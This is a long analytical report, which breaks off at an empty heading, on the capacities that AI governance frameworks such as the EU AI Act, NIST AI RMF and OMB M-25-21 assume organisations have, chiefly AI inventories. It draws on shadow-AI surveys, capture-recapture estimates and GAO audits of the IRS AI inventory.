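# Capacities that AI governance frameworks assume organisations already have

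## What AI governance frameworks require and what they take for granted

AI governance frameworks are the laws, standards and policies that set out what organisations should do when they build or use artificial intelligence. They differ a good deal in legal force but have similar requirements. Organisations should assess, document and monitor their AI systems, and report any harm those systems cause.

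Each of these tasks assumes that somebody in the organisation already has the knowledge to do it. An office that has to monitor its AI systems must know which ones it runs, and often also which model a product contains, what data the product can reach, and whether something has gone wrong. An organisation may have each of these four capacities fully, partly or not at all. Some provisions in the frameworks require an organisation to build one of these capacities, while others require only a task that is impossible without it.

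Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that much of the research on AI governance assumes organisations can do what the frameworks require, and so treats accountability as a problem of design. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how many organisations fall short. Whether the frameworks themselves make this assumption is a separate question that can largely be settled from their wording.

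### The main frameworks and whom they bind

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and is the broadest binding law on AI. It sorts AI by risk, banning a few practices, placing transparency duties on systems such as chatbots, and reserving its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

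Most duties in the Act fall on either providers or deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the hospital is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

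A deployer can become a provider without signing anything. Under Article 25(1), which activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. An organisation whose personnel office starts ranking job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot may have become the provider of a high-risk system.

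Binding US law is narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law imposes duties on a bank that only uses such a model.

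The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and describes outcomes that an organisation should reach, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that a company conforms to it, and a customer can require the certificate in a contract.

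Governments also write rules for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, binds US federal agencies and requires most of them to list their AI uses every year. It also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. These practices include an impact assessment and continuing monitoring.

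### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the heaviest part of the AI Act, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and most of the duties of their providers and deployers. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Recital 40, in the law's explanatory preamble, attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The legislators therefore accepted that the rules had preconditions, but the ones they named all lie outside the regulated organisations. They did not include a deployer's ability to list its systems or make sense of its logs among the reasons.

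Article 49 (registration), Article 72 (monitoring after release) and Article 73 (incident reports) are outside the postponed sections, so under the wording of Article 113, which sets the dates, they have applied since 2 August 2026. But all three depend on the high-risk classification in Article 6, and nearly all of Article 6 is postponed. Recital 40 does not address this mismatch. The most natural reading is that these duties apply to no system before December 2027, because no system yet has the high-risk status that triggers them, though a regulator or court could disagree.

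The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Many requirements already apply. Makers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties under Article 53 since August 2025. The Act's first prohibitions date from February 2025, and two more, on sexual imagery, took effect on 2 December 2026. SB 53 is in force, and federal agencies had until April 2026 to implement M-25-21's minimum practices.

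Some of these current duties require knowledge that the postponed ones also require. Article 5 forbids employers to use AI that infers their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and an employer can be sure it complies only if it knows what its software does. Article 4, which the European Union softened in the same amending law, requires providers and deployers to take measures that support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems. To decide whom to train and in what, an organisation has to know which AI systems its staff use. A company that puts off looking for its AI systems until 2027 may already be breaking one of these rules without being able to tell.

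### Reading a duty backwards

A precondition of a rule is a capacity that an organisation must have before it can carry out a duty, or before anyone can check that it did. Money and goodwill help with every duty, but they are not preconditions in this sense. The test is whether a willing, well-funded organisation that lacked only that capacity could still do what the rule demands. For example, an organisation with no record of its AI systems could not monitor all of them, so the record is a precondition of monitoring. It is not a precondition of appointing a head of AI, because the organisation could do that without one.

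Checking belongs in the definition because an organisation can appear to fulfil a duty when it has not. A deployer that keeps perfect logs for the five systems it knows about will satisfy an inspector who has the same list, even if it also uses systems that are not on it.

A reader can find a rule's preconditions by starting from the act it requires and asking what the organisation must know or have just before it can perform that act. The reader then asks the same question about each answer, until reaching something the organisation can do without further knowledge or something another party has a duty to supply. Most of these preconditions are easy to miss when reading the rule in order, from heading to penalty.

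The official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the EU AI Act. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If an employer uses recruitment software that ranks applicants with AI and marks older people down for no good reason, this would probably count, because age discrimination in hiring breaks EU law.

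Finally, the employer must send the message to the provider, so it must know who the provider is. The provider is the company that put the AI system on the market under its own name, which may be the software vendor or a smaller firm whose tool the vendor resells. The Act helps here because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the provider's identity and contact details.

The employer has to link the harm to the system before it can write the message. Hiring managers also discriminate without software, so a fall in the number of older recruits does not by itself show that the system's ranking caused it.

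Before that, somebody has to notice the harm. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, so only someone who compares many outcomes by age can see the pattern. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, sorted 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database by how they came to light. Internal monitoring caught 24 of them (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The true share caught internally is probably higher, because faults that companies find and fix quietly rarely enter such a database.

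Noticing and linking both require records of what the system did. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only so far as the logs are under their control. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the logs may be there too, leaving the employer little to keep. Six months can also be too short. An employer that spots the pattern nine months after the ranking went live may lawfully have deleted the logs from the first three months, unless another law required it to keep them.

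The logs must also record information relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release and to the deployer's monitoring in use, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual system logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. In the hiring case, such a log would contain the ranking but might not show whether any recruiter looked below the top ten names.

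Before any of the other steps can begin, the employer has to know that the ranking exists. If the vendor added it in an update and one recruiter switched it on, the employer may not know about it, in which case nobody is monitoring it.

The Act specifies where to send reports and requires records and monitoring in general terms, but it leaves the employer to find out that the system is present and that it caused the harm. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts on the day the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. California's 15 days also run from discovery, so under either law the period never starts if the organisation doesn't notice the incident.

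### The duties and the four capacities

The table applies the same reading to the other main duties. "Stated" means the text requires the capacity itself, at least in part. "Hidden" means the duty depends on the capacity but the text does not require it. A dash means an organisation can largely meet the duty without the capacity. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Duty and who bears it | Applies from | Which systems it runs | Which model is inside | What data it can reach | When something goes wrong |
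|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Art. 10: quality of training and test data (provider) | Dec 2027 / Aug 2028 | – | Hidden | Stated | – |
| Art. 12: system can log events (provider) | Dec 2027 / Aug 2028 | – | – | – | Stated |
| Art. 25: duties along the supply chain (old and new providers, suppliers) | Dec 2027 / Aug 2028 | Hidden | Stated | Hidden | – |
| Art. 26: oversee, monitor, keep logs, report (deployer) | Dec 2027 / Aug 2028 | Hidden | Hidden | Stated for input data it controls | Monitoring stated, recognising an incident hidden |
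| Art. 49: registration (provider, public-body deployer) | Aug 2026 on paper | Hidden | – | – | – |
| Art. 53: model documentation (provider of a general-purpose model) | Aug 2025 | – | Stated | Stated for training data | – |
| Art. 72: post-market monitoring (provider) | Aug 2026 on paper | Hidden | – | Hidden | Stated |
| Art. 73: serious-incident reports (provider) | Aug 2026 on paper | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
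| SB 53 and RAISE Act: incident reports (frontier developer) | Jan 2026; Jan 2027 | – | – | – | Hidden in the deadline; SB 53 also makes large developers describe how they identify incidents |
| NIST AI RMF, GOVERN 1.6: inventory (any organisation) | Voluntary | Stated | – | – | – |
| NIST AI RMF, MANAGE 3 and 4: third-party models, incidents (any organisation) | Voluntary | Stated in GOVERN 1.6 | Stated | – | Stated |
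| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A controls (any organisation) | Voluntary | Hidden | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| M-25-21: inventory and minimum practices (US federal agency) | Apr 2025; Apr 2026 | Stated | Hidden | Stated | Stated |

The AI Act is fairly explicit about what providers must do regarding models and data. Article 10 covers the data used to build a high-risk system, including where it came from. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and pass information to the companies that build on them. In 2026, the European Union tightened the rules on what these companies must share with each other. Under the new Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this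 requirement, unless they are supplying general-purpose models. Under the new Article 25(2), if someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Breaches of either paragraph can now lead to fines.

None of these agreements creates obligations to the deployer, which gets the instructions for use and whatever else it can negotiate. Frimpong describes the result as a split in which accountability stays with the organisation and control moves to its vendors. This fairly describes how Articles 25 and 26 fit together, but it is untested as a general law about regulation.

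Providers must monitor their systems after release, but deployers hold much of the evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers* refers to data that deployers "may" supply, so a provider has little to analyse if its deployers don't notice much. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

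Organisations need a version history even to establish whether the exemption for older systems applies. This depends on when the first unit of the system's type and model reached the market and whether its design has changed significantly since. The provider should have this history, but the deployer often will not, although the exemption also determines whether the deployer has duties.

### Asking for an inventory

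The frameworks differ most on the first capacity. GOVERN 1.6 of the AI RMF explicitly calls for organisations to have mechanisms to inventory their AI systems, with resources in line with their risk priorities. M-25-21 goes further by requiring agencies to compile the inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and publish a version of it.

The AI Act gives deployers many duties but no general duty to list their AI systems. Its public database does not fill this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers register most of the systems in Annex III, but deployers register their use only if they are public bodies or act for one. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database repeats this limit. A private employer that uses ranking software therefore does not appear in the database.

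The omission is defensible only for systems that an organisation formally procures. The Act's duties attach to particular high-risk systems, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool by tender receives instructions for use and a product with a conformity mark, so it can comply system by system without drawing up a list. But when a function comes with a software update, or a personnel office puts a chatbot to a new use, nobody hands over a document that identifies either as high-risk.

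ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar gap. An organisation sets the scope of its own management system, so its certificate can be valid even if that scope leaves out AI systems nobody thought of.

Even a complete list of AI systems can record the wrong information. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had a language model play four roles at a consumer lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply the AI RMF to three difficult situations. Half of the 120 answers concerned a conventional model that scores loan risk, and the other half an AI assistant for the staff who decide on loans. The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own roles, but the tasks often failed to reach anyone with the authority to act. The framework also fitted the scoring model better than the assistant, whose risks lay in how people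 relied on it. No real lender took part, and a language model also graded the answers, so the study is closer to a systematic reading of the framework than to evidence about companies. It does suggest that a list entry with the assistant's name and version would miss most of what needs monitoring.

GOVERN 1.6 of the AI RMF calls for an inventory of AI systems but does not ensure that an organisation can compile one. To list its systems, an organisation must first find them, which requires vendors that disclose the AI in their products, purchasing records that identify it, and staff who will admit to the tools they use. The AI RMF can recommend these conditions but cannot create them. M-25-21 adds a deadline, which gives agencies a reason to search, and publication, which gives outsiders a chance to notice omissions. Officials will still leave a language model off the list if they do not know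 that a software update added it.

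## How an organisation finds out which AI systems it runs

An AI inventory is a list of an organisation's AI systems or uses of AI, with an owner and basic facts for each. To make one, the organisation has to decide what counts as AI and what counts as one entry, search for everything that fits, give each entry an owner and keep the list current. The search is usually the hardest part. A purchasing department knows about products bought as AI, but AI also arrives when staff sign up for free tools, when vendors add AI functions to software already in use, and when employees build AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

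### Choosing a definition and a unit

A company that equates AI with chatbots will leave the model that scores its loan applicants out of its inventory. The AI Act's much wider definition covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. A manager often cannot tell from the outside whether a product meets this definition, because a vendor could sort job applicants with either a trained model or handwritten rules. Searching with a broad definition and applying the legal one afterwards is safer, because removing an entry that turns out not to be AI takes a few minutes, whereas nobody will reconsider a system that was never listed.

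The organisation must also decide what counts as one entry in its inventory. A company might license one chatbot, which runs on one language model. The personnel office uses it to rank job applicants, the marketing staff to draft advertisements and the lawyers to summarise contracts. The company has one model, one product and three uses, so it could record one entry or three.

A list of products is the easiest to compile, since it matches the contracts, and a list of models helps when a model turns out to have a defect. But the high-risk categories in Annex III of the AI Act depend on what a system is for, so only a list of uses would show that the personnel office needs attention. The White House memorandum M-25-21 also calls for federal agencies to list uses. The most practical arrangement is probably one entry per use, with fields for the product and the model. A large employer can't list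 every prompt, so it will have to group everyday uses such as drafting text and give separate entries to those that affect people's jobs, money or health.

### Where to search and what each method misses

Every search method relies on a trace that an AI system leaves, such as an invoice or a network connection. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends monitoring the network, examining browser data and sign-on logs, and checking expense reports for unbudgeted AI subscriptions. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) adds browser extensions, access permissions, requests that one program sends to another, and links between software products. The table compares the main methods.

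| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking staff | What people use AI for, including on private devices | Use that staff hide or do not recognise as AI |
| Purchasing and expense records | Paid products and subscriptions | Free tools; AI that a vendor adds under an existing contract |
| Network, browser and device logs | Connections to known AI services; AI programs on work computers | Private phones and home networks; AI functions whose traffic goes to the vendor's usual address; the purpose of the use |
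| Sign-on and access records | Tools and agents with permission to use company accounts | Tools that staff open with private accounts |
| Code scans | Models and AI libraries in software the organisation wrote itself | Bought software, whose code the vendor keeps |
| Vendor disclosures | AI functions inside bought products | Functions the vendor omits or adds later; vendors nobody knew to ask |

Purchasing records are cheap to search because they already exist. Device monitoring costs more and intrudes on staff, and EU data protection law limits it.

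### Unsanctioned use

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools by staff without the organisation's approval or knowledge. An organisation can start by asking staff about it, but those who answer honestly may lose the tool or be reprimanded. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. Anonymous surveys like this can show how common the practice is, but they can't fill an inventory, because the organisation needs to know who uses which tool and for what. More staff would probably come forward if the organisation promised not to punish them than if it banned the tools.

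Network logs record connections to AI services whether or not employees disclose them. DNSFilter, whose product controls which web addresses an organisation's devices can reach, compared its logs with what IT staff believed. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 55.3% of respondents to DNSFilter's survey said employees used three to five AI tools for work, and 0.5% said more than ten. DNSFilter also measured traffic from more than 43,000 North American organisations over two business days in August 2026. The typical organisation connected to five AI vendors, and 15.2% connected to more than ten.

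DNSFilter stresses that 15.2% is about thirty times 0.5%. But the typical organisation's count of five vendors is close to what most respondents said, so the disagreement is mainly about the heaviest users. The two figures also measure different things. One vendor may supply several tools, and a device can contact an AI vendor just because someone opened a web page with a chatbot. DNSFilter also doesn't claim that the people it surveyed worked at the organisations it measured. The comparison is good evidence that IT staff rarely know about the many little-used tools, though the factor of thirty is too precise.

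Some unapproved AI tools are easy to find because employees connect them to a work account, and the connection normally appears in the account's permissions, where an administrator can look it up. In the same survey, 46.1% of respondents said an employee had connected such a tool to the organisation's Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 or single sign-on account. Among organisations whose employees used AI tools for work, 36.8% let them grant access first and notify IT afterwards, and in another 6.5% IT was not notified at all.

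The search matters because people put real data into these tools. The accounting and consulting firm EY reported in March 2026 that 45% of technology executives knew of or suspected a leak of sensitive data through unauthorised generative AI tools in the previous year (EY, 2026). That figure includes suspected leaks, so the share who had an actual leak could be much lower.

### Embedded AI

Embedded AI is harder to find because it leaves few separate traces. Suppose a vendor adds automatic summaries to the customer database a company has used for years. The purchasing record predates the feature, the traffic goes to the same web address as before, and the company cannot scan the vendor's code. Staff who click a button marked "summary" may not think of it as AI, so they don't mention it.

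That leaves inspecting the product and relying on what the vendor discloses. A useful vendor questionnaire would ask which functions use AI, whether they are on by default and which model they run on. It would work better with a contract clause requiring the vendor to give notice before adding another AI function, because otherwise the answers describe the product only as it was on the day the vendor replied. Somebody also has to read the release notes, a task that many companies assign to no one.

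There is little direct evidence on how much embedded AI goes unnoticed in companies. In a survey that IBM (2026) published in June, 91% of respondents said they did not fully understand their AI dependencies across vendors, models and infrastructure. Hardly any large company could fully understand all three, so the figure is of little use for estimating how many AI functions go unlisted.

### Agents that staff create

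EY (2025) found that two thirds of surveyed companies allowed employees to build agents in some form, and that 60% of those had formal, organisation-wide policies for it. About 27% of the surveyed companies therefore allowed it without such a policy.

IF4IT's *AI Governance Is an Inventory Problem* gives the example of a team that builds an agent to reconcile invoices and gives it access to a finance system and a shared mailbox. Months later, the agent's owner has changed jobs and nobody remembers the agent, but its credentials still work. Purchasing records would not show it, because the team built it on a platform the company already paid for. To find it, the organisation would need to check the platforms and simple programming tools staff use to build agents, and the register of accounts that belong to software. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns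 that these accounts are hard to inventory and that fewer than half of the organisations it studied actively secured them.

Unlisted agents seem to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for the security company Token Security. According to IF4IT, 82% of respondents had at some point discovered at least one agent or automated workflow that their IT or security teams had not known about. The Paypers reports this less exactly, saying that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments, but automated workflows are a much broader category and some involve no AI. The other 18% may include both the best-run organisations and those that never looked for unlisted agents.

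In a separate survey of 235 security chiefs by Cybersecurity Insiders and the software company Saviynt, three quarters had found unauthorised AI tools running with credentials or system access that nobody monitored, Dataconomy reports. In another survey, which TechInformed covered, 47% of respondents lacked an automated central inventory of all their agents. Some of them may keep a list by hand, which can be adequate for ten agents but not for a thousand.

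### Estimating how many systems are missing

An organisation with two incomplete lists of its AI systems can roughly estimate how many systems are missing from both by checking how much the lists overlap. Ecologists count animals in the same way. They mark the fish they catch on one day and check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a company's purchasing records show 120 AI systems, its network logs show 90, and 60 systems are on both lists. The logs picked up 60 of the 120 purchased systems, which is half. If they also picked up half of everything else, their 90 entries are half of the true total:

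120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The two lists together hold 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different systems, so an estimated total of 180 means about 30 are on neither list. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 160 to 200.

The main assumption is that a system in the purchasing records is as likely as any other to appear in the logs. Embedded AI violates this assumption. If the company also has 40 AI functions that came with software updates, neither the purchasing records nor the logs will show them, so the counts stay at 120, 90 and 60 and the estimate stays at 180, although the true total is 220.

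The estimate is too low even if both methods find a few of the obscure systems. Suppose a company has 100 conspicuous systems and 100 obscure ones, and each method finds 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. If the methods work independently within each group, about 64 conspicuous systems and 1 obscure one will be on both lists. With 90 systems on each list and 65 on both, the estimate is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125, when the true number is 200. The lists overlap heavily because both methods find mostly conspicuous systems, and a manager could mistake the overlap for a sign that the search was thorough.

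Missed matches make the estimate too high. Purchasing records may give a product's name while the logs give the vendor's web address. If the analyst fails to match 15 of the 60 shared systems in the first example, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 240. The estimate is also too high when the methods tend to find different systems, for instance because the company runs the AI it buys on its own servers, where it contacts no outside service. The lists must also cover the same period and count the same unit, so an analyst cannot compare a list of contracts with a list of vendors without first converting one.

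For embedded AI, a random check works better. A company with 400 software products could draw 50 at random and inspect each one closely with the vendor's help. If 10 of them contain AI that is on neither list, about 80 of the 400 probably do. This takes more work per product, but it works even when the AI doesn't appear in anyone's records.

### Assigning owners and keeping the list current

Each entry needs a named owner who can explain what the system is for and can have it switched off. IF4IT, a private firm that promotes its own inventory templates, treats the owner as the one field an organisation should never omit. It recommends starting with a single platform, team or business area and recording the name, owner and purpose of each agent there. The organisation then adds each agent's permissions and the systems and data it can reach, and later adds links to models and regulations. IF4IT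 offers no evidence that organisations following this order do better. Finishing one area first is still sensible, because a complete list for the personnel office, for example, is enough to manage the risks there.

When an organisation buys an AI product, the person who manages the contract is often not the person responsible for how the product is used. The inventory should name the person responsible for the use, because the contract manager may not know that recruiters have started ranking applicants with a general chatbot. Such a change can turn a deployer into a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act, so the organisation has to update the entry when the use changes.

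An inventory goes out of date whenever someone buys a tool, installs an update, grants an agent new access or leaves the company. Many organisations rely on their approval process to catch such changes, but only 38% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. CIO Dive (2026) also reports that 70% of the 2,000 senior executives IBM (2026) surveyed between January and April 2026 said their teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track.

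Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose software that scans continuously and adds each new AI tool to the inventory, along with the time, the user and the sensitivity of the data. Nobody has tested their design. It could add tools to the inventory sooner, but a person would still have to establish what each tool is for and who is responsible for it. A simpler measure is to show when each entry was last confirmed, so that readers can see which ones have not been confirmed recently.

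### What companies say about their own visibility

Auditors have checked some governments' AI inventories against other evidence, but most evidence about companies comes from surveys in which executives describe their own organisations.

The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, published in September 2026, shows the clearest contrast between policy and capacity (EY, 2026; Neely, 2026). It questioned 202 senior AI executives at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. The margin of error on the second figure is about plus or minus six percentage points.

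The 26% is better read as a minimum, because executives who admit to a blind spot are probably right, and those who report none may have one they haven't found. Approval records would not fill the gap, since *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Formal reviews did find problems at 92% of the organisations that put deployments through one.

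In a larger survey, EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 business and government leaders about monitoring, detection and recovery across their AI agents. Only 6% had all three for most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). A company can know about all its agents and still lack these controls, so 6% underestimates how many have a good list.

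*AI in motion* (2026), from the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries, conducted in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 27% of organisations said they knew where their AI was in use, and 18% said they maintained a current inventory. At least 9% therefore believed they knew where their AI was but had no up-to-date list to check against. IBM published these percentages without the wording of the questions, and calls the inventory "current" in one passage and "complete" in another. A current inventory may still be incomplete, because a company can update its list every week without ever adding embedded AI.

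IBM's annual study of data breaches covers a different group, organisations that have had a breach. The latest edition covers 602 of them, breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM paid for it and analysed the results. The figure for incidents involving unsanctioned AI rose to 43%, from 20% a year earlier. ComplexDiscovery describes this as a share of the organisations, and Cybersecurity Dive as a share of security incidents. Either way, it doesn't apply to companies in general, because every organisation in the sample had a breach. Part of the rise may have occurred because investigators have learned to look for AI.

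The same study may not show that companies are searching less, although it is often taken as evidence of that. ComplexDiscovery reports that regular audits for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%. But the 34% in IBM (2025) is a share of only the organisations with an AI governance policy, which made up 37% of the sample. About 13% of the whole sample therefore had a policy and ran audits, and others may have run audits without a policy. If the new 29% refers to the whole sample, audits may have become more common. IBM also draws a new sample each year, so even if both figures were measured the same way, a change would not show that any particular company had changed its practice.

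Survey results depend heavily on who answers. Almost all the large US companies EY surveyed had an AI policy, but only 32% of the breached organisations in IBM's study had a finished one. Another 33% were still developing theirs and 35% had none. Neither sample represents companies in general. Ponemon chose the organisations in IBM's study by judgement, and its researchers think the sample leans towards those with mature security programmes.

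The sponsors have an interest in the results. IBM sells software for governing AI, EY sells advice on it, and DNSFilter and Saviynt sell security products. A sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers go into the press release, so the published figures are likely to make the gap look wide. Self-reporting tends to make it look narrower, because executives cannot report tools they have never heard of and may not want to admit a failure in their own department. They may also know less than the survey designers assume. When EY tested senior executives in 2025 on the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse.

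These biases have opposite effects, but nobody knows how large they are, so they may not cancel out. The surveys support the conclusion that many large companies with AI policies do not have a reliable list of their AI systems, but they can't show whether the share that has one is closer to 10% or 40%.

### Whether any framework asks for the search

The frameworks that companies follow may be partly to blame for so many having an AI policy but no reliable list of their AI systems. Salahuddin and colleagues made this argument about public bodies in July 2026. They checked five frameworks against ten causes of security failure: NIST's AI RMF, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO 27001 on information security, ISO 42001 on AI management, and COBIT, a framework for managing IT. For unsanctioned AI use, they rated all five "None", which they define as having no relevant provision, rather than "Partial",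 which means general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially.

By this definition, the AI RMF's rating of "None" is wrong. GOVERN 1.6, the inventory clause, is not limited to approved systems. An organisation that took it seriously would have to look for unsanctioned tools, so the clause is at least general guidance and the rating should be "Partial". Salahuddin and colleagues never discuss the clause. They do argue that the AI RMF is meant for developers and deployers of AI, and not for government bodies whose staff adopt tools on their own. An office whose staff draft its letters with a chatbot is using that chatbot in its work, whoever opened the account, so it seems too narrow to defend the "None" by saying that a chatbot on an employee's private account is not the organisation's system.

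Their narrower claim holds up better. They write that none of the five frameworks provides detection controls or a register of approved uses for tools that staff adopt without permission. GOVERN 1.6 specifies no method of detection. Because resources for the inventory follow the organisation's own risk priorities, an organisation that thinks unsanctioned use is harmless can spend almost nothing on looking for it. It could follow the clause's wording with a form that staff fill in whenever they adopt an AI tool, which would miss anyone who prefers not to disclose the tool. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi reach a similar view. Their comparison credits the AI RMF with a "manual inventory" but marks unsanctioned use as "not addressed".

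The other ratings by Salahuddin and colleagues also need checking before anyone relies on them. The researchers credit the AI RMF with an "Explain function", which is not one of the framework's four functions, even though they list those four themselves. They also cite one of its provisions by a code from the Cybersecurity Framework. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements.

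## What audits of government AI inventories found

The best evidence on how complete AI inventories are comes from governments. An executive order of December 2020 and a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, require most US federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. Outside auditors can read an agency's internal documents, question its staff and compare the list with what the agency runs. They can also identify a missing system and ask the responsible official why it was left out, which isn't possible in a survey of executives.

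For several years, government agencies have had official instructions, annual deadlines and a duty to list their AI systems. Few companies have had all three, so if agencies still miss systems, many companies probably do too, although a small company with one purchasing office can find its systems more easily.

### The first broad check

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies. Three reported no AI uses for fiscal year 2022, and the other 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use they listed. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, such as not stating whether a use was planned or already running. Two inventories included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

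GAO found that 5 of 20 agencies had inventories that met the official instructions, but it checked only the entries agencies had reported. An agency that described ten uses perfectly and left out forty could have been among the five. The figures are also old. By the end of 2024, federal inventories held more than 1,700 uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

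### What the IRS had listed

Auditors have to study one agency closely to find systems missing from its inventory. GAO did this at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, between April 2024 and March 2026. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it tested the IRS's inventories from 2022 to 2025 for blank fields and inconsistent dates, read technical documents, and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that seemed to be missing.

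The IRS listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. "Active" included projects that had only just been approved, and 77 of the 126 were still in development. Most of the growth came from new projects, as the IRS had started 84 of the 126 after May 2022. But the agency had also begun 43 uses before August 2022 that did not appear in its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The first list therefore held only 10 of at least 53 uses then under way. The IRS may have lawfully omitted some of the 43, because it drew up that list for publication and could leave out sensitive and research uses.

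Delays continued after the first list. The IRS added another 27 uses several months to more than two years after starting them. For example, it began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its computer systems, but did not list it until June 2025, 31 months later. Anyone who used the inventory in the meantime to decide which systems needed oversight would have missed this tool.

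GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries, about half the inventory. More than a quarter of all entries did not state the expected benefit, and at least a tenth did not name every unit involved. Nearly a tenth did not state whether the use was active or paused, or whether it was in development or already running. This last fault matters most for oversight because readers cannot tell which of these systems need monitoring now.

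The inventory omitted some uses entirely. It did not mention that the company ID.me verified taxpayers' identities for the IRS with AI, including biometric technology. It also left out several contracted AI tools that the Criminal Investigation unit had for gathering online information to build criminal cases. The unit later said it planned to add seven uses. GAO presents these as examples and does not estimate how many others are missing. It knew of the ID.me case from earlier work on identity checks, so it could easily have missed a similar tool in a part of the IRS that nobody had audited.

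### Why the list was incomplete

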